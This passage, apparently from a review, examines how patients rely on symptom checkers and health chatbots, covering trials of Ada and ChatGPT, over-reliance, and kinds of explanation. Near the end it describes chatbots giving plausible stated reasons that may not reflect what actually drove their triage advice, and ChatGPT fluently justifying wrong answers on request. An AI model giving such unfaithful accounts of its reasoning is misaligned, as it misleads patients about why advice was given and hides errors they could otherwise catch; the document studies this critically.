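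A chatbot that chooses its own questions can ask about the onset of a headache without a prepared list if it is already treating a bleed as a possible cause. If it is treating migraine as the cause, it will probably ask about nausea and earlier attacks instead, and each "yes" will make migraine look more likely. Free chat is better at picking up unusual facts that questionnaires don't cover, such as a fall two days before the headache, but only if the patient thinks to mention them.

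A tool could combine the two approaches by letting the patient describe the problem freely, then asking a few compulsory questions about the dangerous causes of that complaint, regardless of which diagnosis seems most likely so far, and finally giving the patient a summary to correct. For a headache, the compulsory questions would cover sudden onset, fever, weakness or numbness, and recent head injury. The wording would still need testing with patients, because someone whose headache became unbearable over five minutes might answer either yes or no to "Did it start suddenly?"

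## When patients follow the advice and when they should

The last condition in the argument for symptom checkers is that patients follow good advice and don't follow bad advice. Even a patient who describes every symptom and gets good advice can ignore it. Researchers can only test this condition by looking at what people decide.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a tool, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the person does with the tool's advice. People may follow a health app they don't much trust because it is midnight and there is nobody else to ask. They may also ignore a trusted app's advice to go to hospital because they have no one to mind the children.

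Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people recruited online and found that respondents trusted chatbots about as much as search engines and health websites but followed chatbots' advice less often.

More reliance is not always better, because the advice may be wrong. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Some researchers call reliance "behavioural trust" and appropriate reliance "calibrated trust", so a paper with "trust" in its title may be about trust itself, reliance or appropriate reliance.

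### Two measures and a worked example

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers ask people to judge a case alone, show them the tool's advice and then ask them to judge it again. They can then calculate two rates:

- Switching rate = people who change to the right answer ÷ people who were wrong at first and got right advice
- Holding rate = people who keep the right answer ÷ people who were right at first and got wrong advice

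Either rate is misleading without the other. Someone who always follows a tool's advice has a perfect switching rate but a holding rate of zero, and someone who never follows it has the reverse.

Suppose that people judging alone are right in 50 of 100 cases and that a tool is right in 70, independently of them. Both are right in 35 cases, only the tool is right in 35, only the person is right in 15, and both are wrong in 15. If people switch to right advice 40% of the time and hold out against wrong advice 70% of the time, the number right at the end is:

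35 + 0.40 × 35 + 0.70 × 15 = 59.5

Suppose the developers add an explanation that makes people more likely to follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong, so that the switching rate rises to 60% and the holding rate falls to 50%. The table shows the effect for this tool and for a worse one that is right in only 40 cases.

| Out of 100 cases | Tool right in 70 | Tool right in 40 |
|---|---|---|
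| Both right | 35 | 20 |
| Only the tool right | 35 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Right at the end (switching 40%, holding 70%) | 59.5 | 49 |
| Right at the end (switching 60%, holding 50%) | 63.5 | 47 |

The same explanation helps users of the good tool and harms users of the bad one, who would have done slightly better with no tool. When compliance rises by the same number of points for right and wrong advice, the change in the final score equals that rise times the difference in accuracy (the tool's minus the person's). Here, users of the good tool gain 4 cases (20% of 20), and users of the bad tool lose 2 (20% of 10).

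People could do much better than 63.5 with the good tool. Copying it every time would give 70. Perfect appropriate reliance, which means ending up with the right answer whenever either the person or the tool has it, would give 85, because both are wrong in only 15 cases. To get beyond 70, people have to be able to tell good advice from bad, and getting them to follow the tool more often doesn't help with that.

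The calculation assumes that people never change their answer when the tool agrees with them. It also counts all errors equally, although under-triage usually does more harm than over-triage. A study should therefore report both rates at each level of urgency.

### A trial with Ada and ChatGPT

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (2025), Kopka, Wang and colleagues used this before-and-after design in March 2024 with 600 people in Germany who had no professional medical training. Each participant read one of 27 Reddit cases from the group's earlier study and chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care. The researchers then randomly showed each participant either Ada's result or ChatGPT's answer for the same case and asked them to decide again. Participants earned six cents if their final decision was right. The paper does not name the ChatGPT model.

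| Right decision | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Doctor's visits | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Most of the benefit from Ada came in the self-care cases. Before seeing its result, people sent nearly everyone with a minor problem to a doctor. Almost three times as many people judged these cases correctly after seeing it. The percentages imply that 34 more people were right afterward across all cases, 29 of them in self-care cases.

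ChatGPT had the opposite effect on self-care cases. The number of people who got them right fell from about 20 to 10, which cancelled out small gains on other cases. Among those who changed their minds after reading ChatGPT's answer, 39 chose more urgent care and 11 chose less urgent care. With Ada, 32 chose more urgent care and 48 chose less. Both groups improved on emergencies, but only about 22 people in each group had an emergency case, so those gains could be due to chance.

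Even with Ada's advice, people did worse than Ada itself, which was right in 19 of the 27 cases (70%). They would probably have scored higher by copying it. But the researchers chose Ada because it is one of the best apps available, so this may not apply to weaker ones.

Participants in the trial saw only a screen with the result. Three researchers entered each case into Ada and used the result that most of them got, while ChatGPT received the full case in a single prompt. The trial therefore doesn't measure the errors that arise when patients describe their own symptoms. Bean and colleagues, whose participants talked to the chatbots themselves, also found no improvement in the choice of care.

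### Counts that do not add up

Kopka and colleagues also report the switching and holding rates, but their counts can't be right. For ChatGPT, they give the switching rate as 57%, or 38 of 52 people, but 38 of 52 is 73%. For Ada, they report that 63 of 170 people who were wrong at first switched to the right advice, but only about 141 of the 301 people in the Ada group were wrong at first.

The figure of 63 is also impossible. If 63 people had switched to the right answer and the net gain was 34, then 29 others must have switched away from it. That makes 92 changes, but only 80 people in the Ada group changed their answer. Kopka and colleagues gave the same counts in their September 2024 preprint, so the journal did not introduce the mistake.

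Most people in the trial evidently kept their first answer. The trial's other totals are consistent with one another and limit how many people could have switched between right and wrong answers. After seeing Ada's result, between 34 and 57 of the 141 people who were wrong switched to the right answer (24% to 40%), and at most 23 of the 160 who were right switched to a wrong one (14%). After seeing ChatGPT's answer, at most 24 of the 135 who were wrong switched to the right one (18%).

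The paper concludes that people can compensate for a tool's wrong advice, and that they ignored wrong advice especially often when it came from ChatGPT. The overall accuracy figures don't establish that people can compensate, because they don't show how many people got wrong advice. The claim about ChatGPT conflicts with the paper's own percentages, which give a holding rate of 72% for Ada and 61% for ChatGPT. The team has made its data public, so anyone could calculate the correct rates.

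### How people reach a decision

The researchers also interviewed 24 people, who thought aloud while using Ada or ChatGPT. From these interviews, they built a model of the decision by adapting one of how physicians reach a diagnosis.

A person first notices symptoms. If they recognise the symptoms and feel certain, they decide at once without consulting a tool. One participant, sure that a case was just water retention, would not even have searched the internet. A person who is uncertain gathers and analyses more information, mostly with the tool. They then have to combine the result with what they already know and believe. If it fits, they accept it, and if it conflicts, they weigh it up, look for more information or give up and see a doctor.

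In the model, people who are certain and wrong most need correcting but are the least likely to open the app, which limits what any symptom checker can do.

Giving up often meant choosing more urgent care than the case needed. One participant was fairly sure that a case was not urgent but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Another saw several very different conditions in the result and decided to see a doctor quickly. A long list can therefore make someone doubt a correct judgment, even if the triage advice agrees with it. The worked example leaves out this possibility.

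Participants judged the tools by signs that have little to do with accuracy in a given case. Some trusted Ada because they believed it drew on a medical database, which one participant said "doesn't lie". Others trusted ChatGPT when it referred back to details they had typed, and lost interest when it gave general advice. But a program can refer back to a detail and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The participants were friends, relatives and acquaintances of the interviewers, and 17 of the 24 had degrees, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting reasons for trust than for estimating how common those reasons are.

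### Over-trust in wrong advice

People followed the advice much more often in an earlier trial by the same group. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (2022), Kopka and colleagues asked 494 Americans whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed medical care. A mock app then contradicted each person's answer, whatever it was, and 78% changed their answer to match the app's advice, including 19 of the 34 people who had said they were completely certain.

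The two trials are more consistent than they look. In the later one, Ada's advice often matched the participant's own opinion, leaving nothing to change, whereas the mock app's advice always differed. The stakes were also low, because the man had athlete's foot, for which self-care is enough, though the researchers thought that seeing a doctor was reasonable too. People who change their minds about an itchy foot might not do so about chest pain. Still, the result shows that an app with no record of accuracy can lead people to change an opinion they were confident in.

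Laypeople also have trouble telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. The researchers then showed laypeople a mix of doctors' answers and the model's high- and low-accuracy answers.

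Readers correctly guessed whether a doctor or an AI model had written an answer only about half the time, and they were just as confident when they were wrong. In a separate experiment, readers who did not know the source rated high-accuracy AI answers above doctors' answers. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow either.

One pair of answers shows how hard it can be for patients to judge which advice to trust. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor wrote that it would not, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. The model wrote that the surgery might help, but without a guarantee. The model's cautious answer sounds at least as sensible as the doctor's firm one to a reader who has never heard of either treatment.

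The study probably makes laypeople look somewhat worse than they are. Shekar and colleagues put an answer in the low-accuracy class if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse, so the class could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The doctors' answers were short replies written for a forum, and PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out that these may not have been their best work. Participants were also reading about a stranger's problem, and they reported what they would do, not what they did. But the central finding, that readers gave high ratings to answers physicians had doubts about, does not depend on how good the doctors' answers were.

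### How a chatbot's persona changes reliance

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) tested with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, whether the voice in which a chatbot gives advice affects how people use it. These workers are local women, most with a high-school education, who advise families on topics such as pregnancy and newborn care. The researchers presented the same health content in four ways: in neutral language, as what other health workers usually do, as stories told by a fellow worker, and in the formal voice of the health department.

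The women liked the storytelling version best, and they often trusted it even when its advice was wrong. They liked the official version least, but its bureaucratic tone led them to pause, check the advice and resist it when something seemed inconsistent. These differences grew in ambiguous situations, where the official guidance clashed with actual conditions. A developer who chose the version users preferred would have picked the one that encouraged the most over-reliance.

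In the mock-app trial, by contrast, neither a picture of a doctor nor an icon for artificial intelligence measurably changed whether people followed the advice. This may be because adding a picture beside the result is a much smaller change than rewriting the advice in another person's voice.

The findings from India may not carry over to patients. Health workers know the official protocols, so an official tone may remind them to compare the advice with what they have learned. Patients have no protocol to compare it with, and the same tone could make them more likely to follow the advice. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with patients, using both right and wrong advice, to test this.

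### From plans to visits in Portugal

Acting on a real decision about care may mean taking a day off work, which participants in an experiment don't have to do. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed real patients from their first plan to the care they used. The patients used Ada through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network, between November 2023 and October 2024. They stated their plan before the assessment and again after reading the result. The researchers then checked CUF's records for visits in the next 14 days and emailed patients who had none.

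Of the 1,470 adults who enrolled, 1,338 gave a plan both times. The researchers could compare only 717 adults' first plans with the care those adults used.

| Level of care | Plan before Ada (1,338 people) | Plan after Ada (1,338 people) | Plan before Ada (717 people) | Care used (717 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 53.0% | 57.3% | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Primary care doctor | 17.8% | 19.7% | 16.3% | 42.1% |
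| Emergency care | 9.4% | 10.8% | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Home or pharmacist | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 12.6% | 5.0% | 13.0% | – |

A third of patients changed their plan after reading Ada's result, many of them because they had been unsure before. Ada recommended primary care to 75% of those enrolled, but only 20% then planned to see a primary care doctor, and the share planning to see a specialist rose slightly.

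Only 45% of patients used the level of care they had chosen just after reading Ada's result, so their intentions were a poor guide to what they did. Far more of them visited primary care than had planned to.

The reason may be convenience. After patients stated their second plan, the app showed them buttons for booking suitable services, such as a video consultation or a same-day appointment. Cotte and colleagues did not record which buttons patients pressed, so they can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of easy booking.

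A panel of three senior doctors judged which level of care each patient had needed. Among patients who did not go to an emergency department, 30% had an appropriate plan before the assessment, 35% had one after it, and 64% ended up with appropriate care. Most of the improvement therefore came after patients had read the result. The panel worked from the notes of visits that had taken place, which may have made the care patients used look more appropriate.

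The doctors also judged that Ada's advice on urgency was the most appropriate in 77% of these cases. Many patients therefore received good advice but still planned to do something else. This under-reliance was mostly harmless, since the typical mistake was wanting a specialist when a general doctor would have been enough.

### Did emergency visits go down?

Cotte and colleagues' figures show a rise in emergency visits, although they write in their discussion that visits fell. Of the 717 patients, 96 had planned to seek emergency care, and 152 went to an emergency department in total. Of the 96, 37 chose something less urgent, while 93 patients who had planned something else went to an emergency department.

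Much of the rise may have been justified. The panel judged 95 of 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not originally planned one. The panel could also assess 29 of the patients who had planned an emergency visit but gone elsewhere, and found that 27 had not needed one. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected broken wrist. Ada had told both to seek emergency care, but they saw an ordinary doctor or a specialist instead.

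Ada Health presents the study as evidence that patients changed their behaviour, not just their intentions. Patients did act differently from how they had planned, but the study had no control group, so it can't show that Ada was the cause. Symptoms change over two weeks, so someone whose fever rises on the third day may go to hospital whatever an app advised on the first, and someone who feels better may cancel an appointment.

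The patients were also unusually keen to see a doctor, because they could join only by sharing their Ada report with one at CUF. Of the 33,746 people invited through the app, 1,470 were included in the study. Among the larger group who completed an assessment, the share planning self-care rose from 13.7% to 16.9%, but it barely changed in the study group. Several of the researchers work for Ada Health, though a statistician at CUF independently audited the analysis.

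Advice is also useful only if the recommended care is open. CUF's in-person primary care closes from Saturday afternoon until Monday, which leaves video consultations and the emergency department. On weekdays 75% of emergency visits were appropriate, compared with 58% at weekends. Some weekend patients may have been advised to see a primary care doctor and wanted to, but could not see one in person.

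### Trying again for a different answer

*Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* (Accorsi, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) examines what people do when an app gives them advice they may not like. The study analysed the records of 62,006 adults who used the urgent-care app of a private hospital in São Paulo from May 2022 to December 2023. Users picked one of 17 complaints, such as headache or abdominal pain, and answered a few questions. The app then told them to go to an emergency department or put them in a queue for a video consultation.

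Users started another set of questions 66% of the time after emergency advice, compared with 9% of the time after being given a place in the video queue. The paper describes these percentages as shares of users, but its count of 114,525 for emergency advice is larger than the number of users, so they must be shares of completed question sets. 63% of users went through more than one set, and one person went through 63 sets.

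Accorsi and colleagues suspect that many users wanted a video consultation and kept trying until they got one. That is plausible, particularly as few went back to correct an answer and most started again with a different complaint. But the records don't include users' reasons for starting again. Some may have had several symptoms, and others may have doubted the advice and wanted to check it. Part of the gap comes from the app's design, because someone already in the queue for a doctor has little reason to start again.

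The records don't show how many of these people went to an emergency department. Those who reached a video consultation spoke to a doctor, and about 14% of them were referred for emergency care. People who use an app that ends with written advice don't get this check by a doctor.

Older evidence also suggests that many people don't act on emergency advice. Miller and colleagues cite a survey of American users of Isabel, another symptom checker, in which 14 of 26 people told to go to an emergency department said they had gone. The sample is small, and nobody checked whether the other 12 needed to go.

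Users interviewed for *That's just Future Medicine* (2024) were more likely to follow an app when they were in pain, when the listed diseases were serious or when the result seemed plausible. Time and other personal circumstances also influenced them. Koch, Steffen and colleagues interviewed 15 Ada users in early 2022 for *Exploring Laypersons' Experiences With a Mobile Symptom Checker App* (2025). Some wanted only to understand a symptom or keep a record of it. One had looked up a familiar sensation that had always gone away before. Someone like that may ignore the triage advice because they weren't trying to decide whether to seek care.

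### What people report in surveys

Surveys reach more people than interviews, but they depend on memory and on how people explain their own choices. Of the 63 people in Yun and Bickmore's survey who had used a chatbot for health information, 30 said they had followed its advice and 12 said they had checked it against another source. This difference is worrying if the advice was wrong, but the survey did not establish whether it was.

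A survey by the insurance marketplace eHealth found larger effects. More than 70% of people who used AI for medical advice had changed a decision about seeking care because of it, including 36% who had decided against care, according to Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users*. The 36% figure combines decisions to skip a visit for a cold, which are good outcomes, with decisions to skip one for a worsening infection, which could be disastrous.

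In the insurer AXA Health's *AXA RESEARCH SHOWS AI IS DRIVING PEOPLE TO DELAY CARE*, 59% of AI users in Britain reported delaying care after digital reassurance, compared with 23% of other people. AI users were also more likely to have sought care they did not need (59% compared with 27%). Despite the title, this comparison can't show that AI caused the delays, because people who worry about their health or are ill more often may be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to misjudge when they need a doctor.

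West Health, a group of American nonprofit organisations, and Gallup asked people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days whether it had given them information or advice they believed was unsafe. 11% said it had. Some of them may have been mistaken, and the figure leaves out advice that people didn't realise was unsafe, which is the kind they are most likely to follow.

### When a patient should overrule the tool

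Patients can't look up whether today's advice is right, but they can often judge whether they disagree with it because of a fact or a feeling. Suppose an app suggests a strained muscle, and the user realises that the pain comes on when climbing stairs and stops at rest. If the app never asked about this, the user has a good reason to doubt the result. Disliking hospitals or having expected a different answer is not a good reason to doubt it.

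When a fact is missing, it is sensible to add it and run the assessment again, because the tool then has a better description of the illness. On the screen this looks the same as what the Brazilian users did when they started over, but choosing a milder complaint to avoid emergency advice makes the description worse.

When a patient and a symptom checker disagree about a possible emergency and no facts are missing, a reasonable rule is to act on the more urgent assessment, whether it is the tool's or the patient's. This is because under-triage, or treating a problem as less urgent than it is, does more harm than over-triage.

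But applying that rule to every minor complaint would remove most of the benefit that Kopka and colleagues found, which came from self-care cases. A patient choosing between staying at home and booking a routine appointment loses little by following an accurate app's advice to wait, as long as they know which changes should make them seek help.

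## Kinds of explanation and what they change

Patients need some way to recognise wrong advice before they can reject it, and the usual suggestion is that a symptom checker should explain its result. An explanation gives the causes of something. In everyday life it answers a "why" question, and such questions usually imply a comparison. A patient who asks "Why migraine?" may mean "Why not a tension headache?" or "Why not a brain tumour?", and a good answer to one may be useless for the other. Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, call the alternative the person has in mind the foil.

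### What patients ask and what makers want

Suppose an app tells a woman that she probably has a urinary infection and should see a doctor today. She could ask four questions about this result:

- Why this condition? Passing urine burns, and she needs to go often.
- Why this urgency? She has a fever, which may mean that the infection has reached her kidneys.
- Why this question? The app asked about pain in her side because that is another sign of a kidney infection.
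- How does the tool work? It compares her answers with descriptions of diseases that doctors wrote.

The burning explains why the app suspects an infection, but not why she should see someone today. If the app explains only why it suspects an infection, she can't judge the triage advice, which matters more for her safety.

Some users get no explanation of why a symptom checker suggested a condition. Penn State's *Explanations in online symptom checkers could improve user trust* quotes a user who complained that a chatbot "doesn't tell me why my symptoms have a match" and gave only a statistic. This person wanted to know which of their answers had led to the suggested condition.

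According to Woodcock and colleagues, makers want an explanation to create enough trust for people to follow the triage advice, which takes pressure off health services, while patients want to understand what is causing their symptoms. These aims conflict only when the advice is wrong, because a persuasive explanation then achieves the maker's aim but harms the patient, who would be better off with one that made the mistake easy to see.

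### Six ways to explain one result

The table shows how six kinds of explanation might look for the woman with the urinary infection.

| Kind | Example | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of inputs | "The main reasons are the burning and needing to go often." | Why this condition |
| Similar past case | "Another woman of your age with these symptoms had a urinary infection." | Why this condition |
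| Counterfactual | "Without the fever, the advice would have been to see a doctor this week." | Why this urgency |
| Reason for a question | "Pain in your side can mean that the infection has reached a kidney." | Why this question |
| Cited source | "This advice follows the national guideline", with a link | Why this urgency |
| Number of others | "8,000 people with your symptoms had a urinary infection." | Why this condition |

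An app can use most of these kinds of explanation to answer more than one question. For instance, it could list the inputs that most affected its urgency rating, or give a counterfactual showing how different inputs would have changed the condition it suggested.

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the result to change. It is short, and it shows the woman which fact to check. If she felt hot but never took her temperature, she now knows that a thermometer reading could change the advice. But the explanation covers only one alternative, which may not be the one she is worried about.

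The number of people with the same symptoms who had a particular condition sounds impressive but means little without the total number who had those symptoms. If 8,000 people with a woman's symptoms had a urinary infection and 80,000 had something else, her chance of having one would be only about 9%.

Woodcock and colleagues looked at ten commercial symptom checkers and found that they typically explained a result in a single sentence. The sentence either named one or two influential symptoms or gave the number of people with the same symptoms who had received the diagnosis. None of the ten let users say what kind of explanation they wanted.

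### Migraine or temporal arteritis

Woodcock and colleagues then tested whether the kind of explanation affects trust. They recruited 750 healthy people in the United Kingdom and showed each a three-minute video of a chatbot questioning a patient with head pain. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine, which most people know, or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of the arteries at the side of the head that can cause blindness. The arteritis video ended with the patient booking an urgent appointment with a general practitioner.

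The researchers randomly assigned each person to one disease and one of four explanation types:

- Influence of inputs: the chatbot named the symptoms behind its diagnosis, such as severe pain in the temples with a painful scalp and jaw.
- Number of others: it said that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis. The number was the same for both diseases.
- Counterfactual: for arteritis, it said that without the pain in the scalp and jaw, its suggestion would have been migraine.
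- No explanation: it gave the diagnosis without a reason.

Participants then answered 12 questions about their faith in the explanation, how well they understood it, whether it satisfied them and whether the patient should follow the advice. For migraine, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust (P=.65). For arteritis, the researchers call the difference marginally significant (P=.09). If the type had no effect, differences at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time. Separate tests of faith and comprehension for arteritis found no significant difference.

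The study could have missed a small effect. The researchers aimed for 200 people per group, but a comparison within one disease had only about 90 to 100 people for each explanation. People in the "no explanation" group had also watched the whole conversation and read a description of the disease, so they had plenty of information to work out a reason themselves.

Trust depended more on the disease. Woodcock and colleagues compared the two diseases within each explanation type and found significant differences for every type except the counterfactual, which fell just short of significance (P=.053). They suggest that people who already know a disease judge the diagnosis by their own knowledge and hardly need an explanation, while people who don't know it need one more. That is plausible, but the videos also differed in symptoms, seriousness and advice, any of which could have affected trust.

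The participants' comments may be the most useful result. Of the 195 people who commented, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease. The counterfactual explanation for arteritis ruled out migraine, but it would not have helped someone worried about a stroke. Woodcock and colleagues therefore recommend that symptom checkers show they have considered the diseases the user has in mind. None of their four explanations did this, so the recommendation still needs to be tested.

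The study can't show whether any explanation leads to better decisions, because it measured trust and a doctor had made sure that all the advice was correct. An explanation that raised trust in these correct diagnoses might have raised trust in a mistaken one just as much. Woodcock and colleagues also conclude that people don't blindly believe a symptom checker, since only 58% of the migraine group and 71% of the arteritis group agreed that the patient should follow the advice. But those who disagreed were rejecting good advice, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would treat bad advice.

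### Three more studies from before ChatGPT

In *Exploring and Promoting Diagnostic Transparency and Explainability in Online Symptom Checkers* (2021), Tsai, You and colleagues interviewed 25 users about the explanations they needed, then built a COVID-19 symptom checker with three kinds of explanation. One gave the reason for each question, another summarised how the user's answers had led to the result, and the third described a patient with identical answers who had received the same recommendation. In a laboratory study with 20 users, the explanations significantly improved several aspects of the user experience.

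According to Penn State's account, users were also more confident in the checker's accuracy, and explanations help people make informed decisions. Greater confidence doesn't establish that people made more informed decisions, because the study's reported gains concern how people experienced the tool.

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) came closer to testing wrong advice. In its first experiment, 80 students played a patient with abdominal pain, diarrhoea and joint pain over six simulated weeks. A fictional system, MediBot, diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and recommended a diet. The patient improved briefly and then got worse. MediBot eventually ordered more tests and changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut.

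One group of students got no explanation. Another got a general introduction to how MediBot works, including an example in which its first diagnosis was wrong. The third got a reason for each decision, with a chart of how likely each disease was. The specific reasons raised satisfaction most around the time the first diagnosis was failing. The general introduction did not raise satisfaction during the illness, but it helped students understand afterwards why MediBot had changed its diagnosis.

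A second experiment, with 113 students and a similar story, compared written reasons alone, written reasons with charts, written reasons with past cases, and no explanation. Adding charts or past cases raised satisfaction and trust in the middle weeks, when the diagnosis was clearly going wrong. Written reasons alone were no better than no explanation. By the end, when MediBot had reached the right diagnosis, all four groups were equally satisfied.

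Alam and Mueller see the extra trust as a benefit, because MediBot had made the most reasonable diagnosis from the facts it had. They worry that without an explanation, real patients might abandon the system or seek a second opinion at this point. But the patient in the story had coeliac disease and was getting worse on the wrong diet, so a second opinion might have led to the right test sooner. The explanations made students more patient with a sensible process but also more trusting of a wrong answer. The experiments did not measure whether students would have gone to a doctor.

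Users may learn more if they can choose what is explained. Sun and Sundar gave 152 people a chatbot that assessed their anxiety (*Exploring the Effects of Interactive Dialogue in Improving User Control*, 2022). One group could ask for the parts of the explanation they wanted, another got the whole explanation at once, and a third got none. The people who could choose found the chatbot more transparent, trusted it more and better understood how it had assessed them.

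This study is stronger than the others in one respect, because it measured what people had learned as well as how they felt. Swayne (2022) reports in *Interactivity improves transparency, deepens trust in AI symptom checkers* that the test had five questions on how the checker determined anxiety levels. However, someone who understands how a questionnaire produces a score may still not notice when the score is wrong for them.

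All four studies predate today's chatbots, which write a new explanation for every answer and let users ask for more. The explanations in the studies were prepared in advance for a handful of results.

### Reasons and sources in chatbot answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment on this newer kind of explanation. The researchers asked 308 Americans difficult yes-or-no trivia questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw answers from an invented model called Theta, half of them wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with reasons, links to sources, both or neither.

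The first two rows of the table show how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The third shows how often they were right overall, and the last applies the same rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

| | Neither | Reasons | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right overall, model right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
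| Right overall, model right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Reasons made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding reasons to the sources undid most of that protection against wrong answers. (People followed wrong answers so readily because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

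For a fairly accurate model, showing both reasons and sources still gives the best overall score, because following the model is usually right. But the gain comes from people following the model more often, and those who saw both still followed 77% of the wrong answers. In triage, some of those would be missed emergencies. The last row also assumes that people would treat a more accurate model in the same way, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

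The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When people clicked after a wrong answer, they were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Other studies also find that many people leave sources unread. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Some of the citations were random, and people who checked those trusted the answers no more than answers without citations. This is encouraging, but an unchecked citation can still make a bad answer look credible.

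In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine chatbots to answer general-knowledge questions. The students looked at or opened fewer than a quarter of the references on every chatbot, yet they were mostly very satisfied with the answers. The study can't show how patients behave, because it had only 12 participants and they had nothing at stake, but its result is consistent with the other findings.

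Medical questions may make people warier of chatbot answers. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Showing sources slightly changed how people viewed an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether it was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers with or without sources or other signs of reliability. General scepticism doesn't help patients pick out wrong answers, because it applies to right answers too.

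Even doctors can misjudge a source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians skin-disease questions. Each physician answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it and answered again. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. The table shows how often they changed or kept their answers.

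| | Physician thought a citation supported the answer | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Held out against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The researchers did not assign the support at random, so it may not have caused the switch. A physician who was already unsure might have been readier to see the citation as supportive. Still, these were specialists reading about their own field, and patients would probably find it harder to tell whether a medical source supports what a chatbot claims.

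General explanations of how language models work seem to change little. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), Zhou, Tu and colleagues showed 384 people descriptions of the risks of using language models for health information. About half also read why those risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities and can't always trace its sources. The added explanation did not significantly change their trust (P=.07) or their confidence in deciding when to rely on a model (P=.77).

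### Why a chatbot's reasons may not be the real ones

A stated reason is called faithful if it describes what led to the answer. A language model writes its reasons as it writes everything else, one likely fragment at a time. If it gives the advice first, it then writes reasons that fit the advice. Those reasons may match the calculation that produced the advice, but nothing in the process guarantees this.

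Kim and colleagues' materials show how easily a model can justify either side of a question. To get reasons for Theta's wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why each one was correct. It wrote a fluent paragraph every time, and they showed these paragraphs to participants with only minor edits.

Many current chatbots write out some reasoning before they answer, which can help because the answer then builds on that text. But something the model never mentions may still influence the answer. In the ChatGPT Health test, a friend's remark sometimes changed the triage advice in borderline cases. A chatbot could give milder advice partly because of such a remark, but cite only the patient's normal temperature. The patient would see a sensible medical reason and not know that the remark had mattered.

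A researcher can test a chatbot's stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If the chatbot says it recommends seeing a doctor today because of a fever, the researcher can remove the fever, start a new conversation and see whether the advice changes. The test needs many repetitions, because chatbots can give different advice for the same case. It can also mislead when either of two facts would have been enough to produce the advice. If the patient also has severe pain, the advice may stay the same without the fever, even though the fever was a real reason.

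Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they understood its replies. Nine thought the replies explained, at least partly, how ChatGPT had reached its answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

A question-based app can explain its results better because it can report its calculation. It can produce a counterfactual by changing one answer, running the assessment again and stating what changed, if anything, but only if its makers build the explanation that way. In Woodcock and colleagues' simulated chatbot, the symptoms in the explanations came from a medical adviser's knowledge of what would matter to a doctor. Such reasons can be medically sound without showing how an app reached its result.

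### Can reasons help patients catch mistakes?

The case for explanation as a safeguard is that patients who see the reasons for wrong advice will notice that something is off and reject it. This depends on three premises:

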